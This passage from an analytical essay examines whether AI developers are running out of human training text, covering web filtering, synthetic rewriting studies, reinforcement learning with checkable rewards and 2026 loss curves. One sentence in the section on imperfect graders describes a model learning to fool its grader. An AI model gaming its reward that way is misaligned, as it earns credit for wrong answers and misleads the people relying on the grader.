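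Duplicates add to the doubt, because much of the unused 98% of the pool is text that developers have already used. Common Crawl revisits pages, so the same text recurs throughout the full archive, but a random sample of 670 million tokens from 240 trillion will rarely contain two copies of anything. The small experiments therefore tested raw text with almost no duplicates. Hugging Face built its English dataset *FineWeb* from 96 Common Crawl archives. Light filtering left about 36 trillion tokens, and deduplication and further cleaning reduced that to 15 trillion.

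Overtraining weakens the case for using raw text because it favours small models, which gain least from poor pages. The 15-million-parameter runs show that training on more text does not make up for a model's small size. A company could still train one very large model on all the text and distil it into smaller ones, but it would have to pay to train the large model first.

### Curation by a language model

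A filter can only keep or drop a whole page, but many pages contain a good paragraph surrounded by menus, advertisements and cookie notices. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) replaced both the extraction program and the filters with a language model. The model receives a page's raw HTML and a plain-English description of useful training text, then either writes out the useful text or discards the page.

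From the same Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters trained on the result reached up to 12.9% lower bits per byte than models trained on either alternative. This combination of more text and lower loss at modest sizes is better than the Stanford experiments suggest looser filtering alone would achieve, presumably because the method also removes the bad parts of the pages it keeps.

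Running a large language model over billions of pages would be very expensive, so Liang trained three small programs to imitate it: a fast word-based classifier and two networks of 26 million and 68 million parameters, applied in sequence. They agree with the large model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page. Surprisingly, the text they selected was better for training than the text the large model selected, with a best loss a further 5.3% to 9.1% lower on the two larger models. Liang used them to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, about 2.4 times as much web text as Beam's developers had in all languages.

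The factor of 13.5 overstates what generative curation adds to the supply, because Nemotron-CC's pipeline already recovers about ten times as much text as DCLM's from these pages. The gain over the best earlier pipeline is a factor of 1.3. If DCLM's pipeline keeps about 1.6% of Liang's pages, as it did of its own pool, then 13.5 times as much is about 21%, almost exactly the share that Villalobos and colleagues assumed when they estimated the stock. Generative curation therefore shows that their assumption was realistic but does not enlarge their estimate.

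### What open collections already hold

Marin, a project to train large models in public, has inventoried 152 open datasets containing 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). Removing duplicates across all the datasets took out 2.33 billion documents, or 2.13 trillion tokens. Removing documents that contained benchmark answers took out another 0.014 trillion tokens, leaving about 23.1 trillion.

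That would be enough to train an ordinary open model today, since Held puts recent training runs at 15 to 40 trillion tokens, but not one twice as large without repetition. The inventory also includes code, mathematics problems, scanned books and records of AI agents at work, so not all of it is human text from the web. Most of the volume comes from a few organisations that started from the same public archives, chiefly Common Crawl, so adding more datasets of this kind will mostly add copies.

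Marin keeps low-quality text and decides how often to use it. Its software sorts documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, 200 groups in all. The team then trained more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark scores from each group's share. This is a sensible compromise between filtering and using everything, but the team set the shares using small models, so the best mixture for a large run probably contains more low-quality text than the one chosen in these trials.

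The leading companies probably have more text than the open collections. Hall (2026) notes in *There is no posttraining data commons* that the large developers seem to have moved on from Common Crawl to their own crawlers. Open collections are therefore a lower bound on what a company can gather, and how much more the companies have is not public.

### Text outside ordinary web pages

Some text is in formats that web pipelines skip. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* recovered more than 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages from PDF files alone. Hall estimates that open-source programmers have written a couple of petabytes of code, which would be around 500 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. That figure covers everything in the archives, however, and Beam's developers ended up with 3.6 trillion unique tokens of code.

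Libraries hold text that never reached the web. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, which Google began scanning in 2006. They contain 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 per volume. At that length, 10 trillion tokens would take some 40 million books. Most books are still in copyright, so a developer would need to license them, as it would newspaper archives. The terms and sizes of such deals are mostly private.

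These sources are small compared with the roughly 100 trillion unique usable tokens. If demand doubles every year, 3 trillion tokens of PDFs cover about two weeks of growth, and Harvard's books cover about a day. The sources are valuable for their quality, since a page from an edited book may be worth training on many times.

Only private text, which has the privacy problems already described, and recorded media are large enough to delay the date when human text runs out by a year or more. The estimate for text and media together is very uncertain, with an upper end 50 times its lower end. Speech is easier to reason about because a program can transcribe it. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech contains 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens would require more than 80 million hours of recordings.

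### How many years the reserve covers

The answer depends heavily on the starting point. Each factor below converts into years at the forecast's rate of demand doubling every year.

| Change in how developers use the web | Factor | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| From Nemotron-CC's pipeline to generative curation | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| From the 20% of the web that the forecast assumes to all of it | 5 | 2.3 |
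| From DCLM's pipeline to generative curation | 13.5 | 3.8 |
| From DCLM-Baseline to the whole unfiltered pool | 63 | 6.0 |

The six years in the last row are the strongest version of the claim that filters create the scarcity, but they can't be added to the forecast because they are measured from developers keeping 1.6% of the web, while the forecast is based on 20%. Starting from 20%, using every page would add at most 2.3 years, and about one year less if half of the remaining text is copies. These estimates also assume that a token from a discarded page is worth as much as one from a page that passed the filter. The Stanford experiments show only that discarded text has some value to a large enough model.

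The unused text in old archives is also a one-time gain. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.2 billion pages, of which 768 million came from addresses the project had never visited. At about 7,000 bytes of text per page, those new addresses hold about 1.3 trillion tokens. Twelve such crawls a year would add about 16 trillion tokens before any filtering, or about 3 trillion if developers keep a fifth. DeepSeek's largest 2026 run used 33 trillion. Once developers have gone back through the old archives, each year's new web pages will supply only a small part of the text used in a single large run.

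## The case that models can write new training text

Some researchers propose using language models to write new training text instead of searching old archives for it. They argue that a model can turn one document into many useful ones, so developers can use compute to produce more training text. In *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026) argues that human text is getting scarcer while running a model is getting cheaper, so a developer who runs short can either stop scaling or generate more text. Tramel, who researches synthetic data at NVIDIA, estimates that a 3-billion-parameter model can write a billion tokens for $14 to $35 on 2024 chips and for $0.75 to $3.70 on 2026 chips. At the 2026 price, 10 trillion tokens would cost at most $37,000.

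The harder problem is making the text worth training on. Microsoft's Phi models were an early attempt, trained partly on textbooks that other models wrote from lists of topics. Their synthetic text grew from about 7 billion tokens for Phi-1 in 2023 to about 400 billion for Phi-4 in 2024. Tramel thinks this approach can't reach trillions of tokens, because nobody can list everything a model should know. A model that writes freely also repeats itself. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* reports that when Claude was asked for stories about a historic event, three of the four it wrote were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. The web already contains the rare facts, often badly presented, so most current methods have the writing model (the writer) rework a source document.

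### Rewriting pages in new styles

The simplest method is to give a model a web page and an instruction, such as "turn this into a list of questions and answers", and train on both the result and the original. In Tramel's example, the source sentence gives California's 2019 electricity output as about 285 terawatt-hours, nearly one-fifth of it solar. The new sentence gives the same facts in different words, such as "close to 20%" for "nearly one-fifth".

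Tramel's lecture collects several early results. In a 2024 experiment, 85 billion tokens of rewritten web text trained a model about as well as 300 billion tokens of the original text. In tests for Kimi K2, Moonshot found that training once on each of ten different rewrites of a text worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite. In a 2025 project called BeyondWeb, a model trained on 23.2 billion tokens matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an older open corpus, though better source pages may explain part of that gain.

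The most careful study is by Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. Unlike earlier work, it charges for the writing. If the writer has W parameters, reading the source costs 2W operations per token and producing the rewrite costs another 2W. For a student with N parameters that trains on D tokens, a share R of them rewritten, the total is

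C = 6ND + 4W × R × D

SmolLM2, the model that rewrites the text, has 1.7 billion parameters. Writing a token takes about twice as much compute as training a 550-million-parameter student on it, but a twentieth as much as training a 22-billion-parameter student on it. The best share of rewritten text therefore rises with the compute budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22.

The team fitted this forecast on much smaller runs, then tested it by training four models at the larger budget. Each had 22 billion parameters and was trained on 76 billion tokens. The natural text came from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages, and the rewrites were question lists, tables, tutorials and mathematical explanations. The table gives bits per byte, where lower is better.

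| Share of text rewritten | 16 varied text sources | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.061 | 0.731 | 1.328 | 1.042 |
| 32% | 0.983 | 0.700 | 0.842 | 0.587 |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.698 | 0.820 | 0.568 |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.719 | 0.800 | 0.529 |
| The writer itself | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.697 | 0.426 |

The forecast of 32% gave the lowest loss on varied text. By the fitted formula, a model trained only on natural text would need about five times as many tokens to match it. Another fit to the same experiments gives twelve times, with a range from 6 to 45. For mathematics and code, training only on rewrites worked best.

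The gain depends heavily on the source corpus. When the team repeated the test at a small scale with pages from DCLM, a better corpus, the best share fell to about 10% and the gain to about a fourteenth of its former size. By the team's formula for DCLM text, that gain equals the effect of about 10% more tokens.

### Recovering discarded pages

Rewriting can also make use of pages that filters would discard. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) started from web text that had passed simple rules but not DCLM's quality classifier, which keeps the best tenth. Meta's Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, identified each page's purpose and then wrote an improved version. A second classifier kept the best tenth of the rewrites.

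The team then trained models on the best original pages alone, on those pages plus the rewrites, and on the best tenth of a web pool twice as large. All runs of a given size trained on the same number of tokens, so smaller collections were repeated more, up to four passes. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, with 0 equal to guessing and 1 perfect.

| Model size | Best original pages | With rewrites added | Best pages from twice as much web text |
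|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.289 | 0.299 | 0.294 |
| 3 billion | 0.362 | 0.375 | 0.369 |
| 7 billion | 0.420 | 0.445 | 0.425 |

At all three sizes, adding the rewrites helped more than adding a second batch of web text. About 82% of the rewrites came from pages that the filter would have dropped. Training on the rewrites alone gave worse results than training on the original pages, with a score of 0.270 at the smallest size.

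The method takes a lot of compute. For the largest model, the writer had to read 345 billion tokens. Reading them takes about eight times as much compute as training the model did, and writing the new text takes more. Nguyen and colleagues reply that a developer can train many models on the same rewrites, which spreads the compute across them. A smaller writer would also use less compute, but they chose a large one so that it could fill gaps in the pages with its own knowledge.

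### Writing questions and reasoning from sources

A page can also prompt exercises. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, built a system called SynthLLM that wrote mathematics problems from about 520,000 web documents. It used three methods:

- extracting the questions a page already contains and writing similar ones
- listing the concepts a page teaches, choosing some at random and writing a question that combines them
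- linking concepts that appear together across the collection, following those links at random, and writing a question from the two documents that best match the result

Another model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, wrote the answers, and nobody checked them. The team fine-tuned Meta's small Llama models on the resulting 7.4 million examples, about 4.5 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 71.3% of the problems in MATH, a standard test of competition mathematics, compared with 48.9% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same model.

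Qin and colleagues fitted the error rate with a modified scaling law:

error = B / (K + D^b) + E

K represents the model's knowledge before it trains on any synthetic text, and E is the error that remains however much synthetic text it trains on. Extending the curve to larger D gives the 8-billion-parameter model 81.6% at 300 billion tokens and only 83.2% at 4 trillion. Microsoft Research's summary for general readers, *SynthLLM*, presents the levelling-off at 300 billion tokens as a finding, but the largest run used nearly 70 times fewer tokens. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning on mathematics, so they are weak evidence about a limit for pretraining.

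A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative about scarce text. The team took 2,000 documents and wrote up to 150 questions from each. The two methods that combine concepts were still improving the model at 300,000 questions, but two common alternatives, rewording existing questions and rewriting them for different imagined readers, had stopped helping by then.

Other projects add reasoning to pretraining data. Tramel describes an NVIDIA method in which one model reads a passage about a chemical reaction and writes a question from it, and a model then answers step by step without seeing the passage. The answering model therefore supplies the reasoning and takes only the topic from the passage. Developers can also have a model translate a Python function into C++, then run the translation and discard it if it fails.

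### Linking related documents

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes EntiGraph, a method for helping a model thoroughly learn a small specialised library, such as a company's. A model first lists the people, places and ideas in the documents, then writes new passages about how pairs or groups of them relate, so the same fact turns up in many contexts.

The researchers used GPT-4 to expand 1.3 million tokens of articles into 455 million, then continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the result. The model's accuracy on questions about the articles rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same method, reports that the model gained 80% as much accuracy as it would have from having access to the articles while answering. Repeatedly rewording the articles stopped helping much sooner.

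The 350-fold expansion does not multiply the useful training data by 350, because the questions covered only the original 1.3 million tokens of articles. More text about those articles does not prepare a model for other subjects. The result does show that an ordinary model learns only a small part of what a text contains when it reads the text a few times.

### Synthetic text in published recipes

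Developers now use these methods at full scale. About 40% of Phi-4's training text was synthetic, by Tramel's count, as were 1.9 trillion (30%) of the 6.3 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. BeyondWeb and Alibaba's Qwen3 each used trillions of synthetic tokens. When NVIDIA made the question-and-reasoning text described above 4% to 8% of a training mixture, scores improved in mathematics, code and general knowledge. In 2026 Hugging Face researchers released FinePhrase, which contains about 1.35 billion rewrites of FineWeb-Edu pages, all written by SmolLM2. Tramel describes the best open recipe in early 2026 as good source pages, cheap rewriting in many styles and a careful mixture of the two.

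The synthetic shares cluster near a third, which is also where Roberts and colleagues' large run did best. They cite an earlier study of more than a thousand models in which mixtures with about 30% rewritten text also did best, and rewritten text alone did worse than natural text. At 30%, synthetic text adds only 43% to the number of natural tokens, enough to cover about half a year of growth in demand. Any larger gain has to come from models learning more from rewritten tokens than from the tokens they replace.

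### The writer's own knowledge

A problem with most of these results is that the model writing the new text was trained on far more than the experiment's corpus. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over 400 times the 34.5 billion tokens of original text in the largest experiment in *Recycling the Web*. If Llama 3.3 adds a fact to a page while improving it, the student learns something from those 15 trillion tokens. This is sequence distillation, and it doesn't help a developer whose best model has already been trained on all the available text.

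Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may add knowledge, and one of their results suggests it did. On a broad exam of academic subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.6% with the original pages, 35.6% with pages from twice as much web text and 44.7% with the rewrites. Better writing alone can't easily explain a twelve-point gain. But the exam is multiple-choice, and question-and-answer text from Nemotron-CC also sharply raised scores on it, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

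The results from Roberts and colleagues contain similar hints. A third of the average gain on varied text came from programming languages alone. The model that wrote the synthetic text had trained on large collections of code and mathematics, which FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks. On ordinary web pages and Wikipedia, the fitted formula put the best share of synthetic text at zero throughout the range of budgets the team used to fit it.

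As the team also points out, its 32% model beat the writer on 10 of the 16 sources, so the writer's ability is not a ceiling. The model trained on natural text alone had already beaten the writer on six of those 10, presumably because it was 13 times larger than the writer, so rewriting accounts for the other four.

Some evidence suggests that students don't mainly absorb the writer's knowledge. If they did, better-informed writers should help more. But Tramel reports that 3-billion-parameter writers produced text as useful as 8-billion-parameter writers did, and that the writer with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best text. These results don't rule out knowledge transfer, though, because even a small modern model has read trillions of tokens.

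### Writers trained on the same corpus

The direct test is to train the writer on the same corpus as the student. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, did this with a method that works in three steps:

1. A program compares all the documents in the corpus and pairs up those with similar content, such as a research paper and code that implements it.
2. The team takes a model already pretrained on the corpus and trains it further to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
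3. That model writes new documents from the whole corpus, and a fresh model of the same size trains on the real and synthetic text together.

In the smallest experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model had 10 billion unique tokens of real text and a budget of 200 billion training tokens. A baseline model trained on that text 20 times. The bootstrapped model trained on it 12.5 times and on 75 billion tokens of synthetic text once. A third model, called the oracle, trained on 200 billion unique tokens of real text. Two larger experiments used 50 billion unique tokens and a budget of a trillion. The oracle in those experiments had only 482 billion unique tokens, about ten times as many as the baseline instead of twenty.

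| Model size and training budget | Baseline accuracy | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from more real text | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, 200 billion tokens | 47.66% | 2.32 points | 5.54 points | 42% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 55.35% | 0.84 points | 1.73 points | 48% |
| 6 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 58.29% | 1.32 points | 2.26 points | 58% |

The accuracy figures average six question-answering tests. Synthetic text helped less with predicting ordinary text. On a held-out web collection, it gave about half of the oracle's improvement in perplexity in the smallest experiment, but only 17% and 29% in the larger two. An automated check also found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smallest experiment and in 6.5% of those from the 6-billion-parameter writer, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

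Yang and colleagues' gains are hard to convert into a multiplier because the oracle's advantage does not grow evenly with its text. If scores rose with the logarithm of unique text, these shares would imply a multiplier of three to four. But earlier work found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, so five times as much text would already have given the oracle nearly all of its gain. On that assumption, the multiplier is about two to two and a half.

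Roberts and colleagues ran a similar test with rewriting. They took a fixed corpus of 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and trained a writer model on one pass through it. A model that has only been pretrained does not follow instructions, so they fine-tuned the writer on 7 million tokens of rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much stronger outside model. The writer then rewrote the corpus repeatedly, and student models of the same size trained on mixtures of original and rewritten text.

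With a 3-billion-parameter student and the largest budget, the best mixture was 71% rewritten text. The student read about 58 billion tokens of rewrites, or about 12 versions of each passage, and read the original text nearly five times. Its loss was about 1.165 bits per byte. A student that used the whole budget to reread the original text overfitted badly and finished at 1.512, and its lowest loss during training was 1.241. By the team's formula for ordinary FineWeb-Edu text, the improvement is equivalent to having roughly four to six times as much unique text, depending on which natural-text run serves as the baseline.

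Neither study completely excludes outside knowledge. Yang and colleagues used a small outside model, Qwen3-Embedding, to decide which documents were similar, though it contributed no text. The 7 million tokens from GLM-5.2 make up only 0.14% of Roberts and colleagues' corpus, but a control suggests that even small amounts of outside knowledge matter. When they gave a 1-billion-parameter writer the longer post-training course that Hugging Face used for SmolLM2, the students' loss fell by a further 0.046 bits per byte on average. Four-fifths of that improvement came from two of the 16 sources, one of which was programming languages.

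In another control, 1-billion-parameter students learned about as well from text written by a 3-billion-parameter model as from text written by a model their own size. At the best mixtures, using the larger writer closed at most 22% of the performance gap between 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter students.

The next table converts all the results into years of growth in demand, assuming demand doubles every year. The multipliers for the last two rows are the estimates explained above.

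| Method | Writer's training text | Data multiplier | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting discarded pages | Trillions of outside tokens | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| BeyondWeb, against RedPajama | Outside text | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| Rewriting FineWeb-Edu pages | 11 trillion outside tokens | About 5 | 2.3 |
| Rewriting, with DCLM as the natural text | 11 trillion outside tokens | About 1.1 | 0.1 |
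| Bootstrapping from related documents | Same corpus | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| Rewriting FineWeb-Edu pages repeatedly | Same corpus | 4 to 6 | 2 to 2.6 |

The last two rows matter most for the data wall, because a leading laboratory has no model trained on more text to learn from. They suggest a gain of one to two and a half years beyond what ordinary repetition provides. I trust the lower end more, since FineWeb-Edu is a narrow corpus and rewriting helped far less on DCLM. Both experiments also used corpora thousands of times smaller than the stock of usable human text and trained the baseline model on them for many passes. A developer that has trained on its text only once or twice has less to gain.

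### Easier facts, more variety or new information

People often conflate three claims about synthetic text: that rewriting makes facts easier to learn, that it adds variety, and that it adds information, which is the strongest of the three.

There is good evidence that new versions of a text can make its facts easier to learn. Yang and colleagues note that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A", so a passage that states the reverse teaches it something the original sentence did not. EntiGraph works this way. The original articles contained every fact its student learned about them in 1.3 million tokens, but the student needed hundreds of versions to absorb most of those facts. GPT-4 may have already known some of the articles, which weakens this example.

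There is also good evidence that variety in the generated text helps, which explains why some methods stop working. Rewording questions from 2,000 documents soon stopped helping, but recombining their concepts kept helping. The student model that Roberts and colleagues trained kept improving on fresh rewrites at amounts of training where repeating the same pages made it worse. Variety has a limit, because a model can rewrite a page in only so many useful ways, and nobody has yet measured that limit for a large corpus.

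Nothing so far supports the claim that a model can add information to the corpus it was trained on. Its output depends only on that corpus, the instructions and random choices, so it can't report a fact that the corpus neither states nor implies. This fits the results of Roberts and colleagues' test, in which rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but on question answering, which depends more on knowing facts, the 3-billion-parameter student did better with natural text alone until the budget exceeded six passes. A model can still write out conclusions that no single page states, by combining two documents or working through a calculation. An outside check, such as running a program, can add information about which conclusions are right.

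An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would split a corpus into a main part and a smaller part containing facts that appear nowhere else, then train one writer model on the main part and an identical one on both parts. Each writer would rewrite only the main part, and a separate student model would train on each set of rewrites plus the original pages. Researchers would then test the students on facts stated in the main part, facts that follow only from combining several of its pages, and facts found only in the smaller part.

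The score of the better-read writer's student on facts from the smaller part would measure how much knowledge passes through rewriting. The other student should score no better than guessing on those facts. On the combined facts, the student of the writer trained on the main part alone might beat a model trained repeatedly on the same pages with the same compute. If it did, and kept its lead as the corpus grew, then writing would be producing usable knowledge that ordinary training misses.

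## The case that progress no longer depends on new text

Some researchers argue that most progress now comes from better algorithms and from training on outside checks, such as running the code a model writes, so a shortage of text need not slow it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Mowshowitz similarly concludes in Don't Worry About the Vase that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The one exception he allows is GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

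### Learning from checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The current form, which Raschka calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming problem with a set of tests. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts the same problem many times. The attempts differ because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities.
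2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training software raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored above the model's average and lowers the probability of the rest.
4. The improved model attempts the next batch of problems.

Suppose a model has three ways of attacking a problem, which it tries 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and only the third works. The average reward is 0.1. On average, each round moves the logit behind each approach in proportion to

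p × (reward − average reward)

where p is the probability of the approach. That gives −0.06 for the first approach, −0.03 for the second and +0.09 for the third, which takes over after enough rounds. If most people who wrote about such problems used the first approach, training on their text would have taught the model to prefer it.

The same process can find solutions that no text contains. A model may have read about every step of a long solution but never in that order. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model picks a workable step 70% of the time. It gets all 20 right about once in 1,250 attempts, so 5,000 attempts have a 98% chance of including at least one success. Training on that success then makes it easier to repeat.

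Pretraining still matters a great deal here. If a weaker base model picked a workable step only half the time, it would succeed once in about a million attempts, so the search would take more than 800 times as many. When every attempt fails, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. This fits Pachocki's argument that most newer methods draw on intelligence that comes from training on a very large body of data.

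Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to save text. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only 0.47 bits on average if the model succeeds a tenth of the time. Human code as long as a 10,000-token attempt would contain about 11,000 bits of surprise for a model with a loss of 0.76 nats per token. Much of that surprise is noise, but the difference is still very large. A developer short of text can generate as many attempts as it wants if it has the chips and enough problems with good checkers.

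### Passing the results to other models

Finding a solution takes much more compute than copying one. In the example above, the model writes 1,250 attempts for each success, which at 5,000 tokens each is more than 6 million tokens. Another model can then learn from the successful attempt without repeating the search. It can train on those 5,000 tokens with the ordinary loss, which is sequence distillation. If the developer has the first model's probabilities, it can use logit distillation on the same solutions.

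The training text in this case is new, and its value comes from the checker, whereas nobody checked the answers to the mathematics problems that Qin and colleagues generated. To build a test for its models, the startup Magic had the model Kimi K3 write step-by-step solutions to private mathematics problems, then kept only those with correct answers. A developer could just as easily add such solutions to a pretraining corpus, so the gains from reinforcement learning in one generation of models can become training text for the next. A company can also train its models on a rival's answers.

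Distillation of this kind teaches problem-solving much better than it teaches facts. A model can't learn by trial and error what a judge said in an unpublished case, or what happened in a small town last year, unless it already had a fair chance of guessing the answer, so those facts still have to come from someone's writing.

### GPT-4o and o3

The best evidence that abilities can grow without better pretraining comes from comparing models with nearly the same loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki's proposal for common limits based on loss. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the reply compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these figures:

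| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. That is about 16 months of progress at Epoch AI's trend of 16.6 points a year for the leading models. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher, but it was still 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

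*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. That contribution can't be fully separated from other changes, because Epoch AI notes that within a few months developers used more reinforcement learning, used more compute to answer each question and had models produce long reasoning. These changes reinforce each other, since reinforcement learning teaches a model to use the extra thinking time. None of them requires new human text, so the gain supports the case that progress no longer depends on it, whichever change contributed most.

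The effect was large enough to show in the industry's overall progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models.

A statistical study of open models separates the two sources of progress for a wider group. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted

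capability score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The formula, which uses loss adjusted for differences between tokenizers, explained 90% of the variation in scores. Its last term, c, is the progress that models make without any improvement in pretraining. It came to 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of that improvement did not depend on lower loss.

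If a shortage of text stopped pretraining loss from improving at all, and these results carried over, progress would continue at about half its present speed. Ivanov is unsure that they carry over to the leading closed models. The gains at fixed loss also came while developers were getting steadily better base models, and the date term includes anything that improved over those 18 months, such as learning from stronger models' answers.

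The fast growth may also be a one-time gain. If a developer starts by spending 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, then multiplies that amount by ten each year while pretraining stays the same, the two are equal after two years. After that, reinforcement learning can keep growing that fast only if the total budget does too. The blogger nostalgebraist describes a pattern that fits this in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025, but neither company has sped up twice. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later, could explain both jumps. On this reading, it raised the rate of progress once, and there is no reason to expect it to do so again.

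### Where nobody can check the answer

Many valuable tasks have no automatic checker. A program can test code, but it can't determine whether a historical essay is fair, a business plan is wise or a line of research is worth starting. Developers can ask people or another model to grade such work, but then the student model learns the grader's preferences, including the mistaken ones.

Small error rates in a grader do the most damage on the hardest problems. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are right.

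| Model's success rate | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Suppose a model answers correctly 1% of the time, and its grader accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. About five out of six rewards then go to wrong answers, and the model learns to fool the grader. An exact checker, such as software that verifies formal proofs, avoids this problem, which is why reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming. Models usually have a low success rate on problems that no text has solved, so those problems need a nearly perfect checker.

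Gains may also not spread far beyond the settings in which developers train. Of four measures that Epoch AI examined, three sped up as reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which did not, came from WeirdML, a benchmark that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on conditions like these. Because WeirdML's answers can be checked, the problem there was a lack of practice rather than a missing training signal.

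### The published loss records

OpenAI apparently neglected pretraining for a time, as leading companies might be expected to do if progress no longer needed better pretraining, but its losses fell sharply in 2026. Pachocki's record covers 13 base models, tested on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that they had not trained on. GPT-4's loss was 0.91, and GPT-4o and o3 were still near 0.90. Mowshowitz notes that even GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, had improved little on it. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the losses went below 0.8. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

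Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two joined straight lines to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026, after which the loss fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast as before. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's window in about five months.

Steady growth in compute can't explain such a break, so something else changed in early 2026. In the corrected scaling formula, the loss a developer can still remove falls roughly as compute to the power −0.18. Quadrupling compute each year therefore removes about 22% of what remains, and each year's fall is smaller than the last.

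One possible explanation is a backlog of research. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of research results at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, in much the same terms. The company could then also use compute it had not yet put into pretraining. This explanation is plausible, though gw offers it as the default, not as established fact. If it is right, the flat years before 2026 are poor evidence of a text shortage, because OpenAI was not making the larger runs that would have needed more text.

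Measurement may also partly explain the curve's shape. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a worry that the published figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 1.01, which would hide real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, and Anthropic's figures make it less likely that the whole fall is one.

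Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than the earlier models and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Each company uses its own test data and tokenizer, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. Still, both companies' losses fell sharply in 2026.

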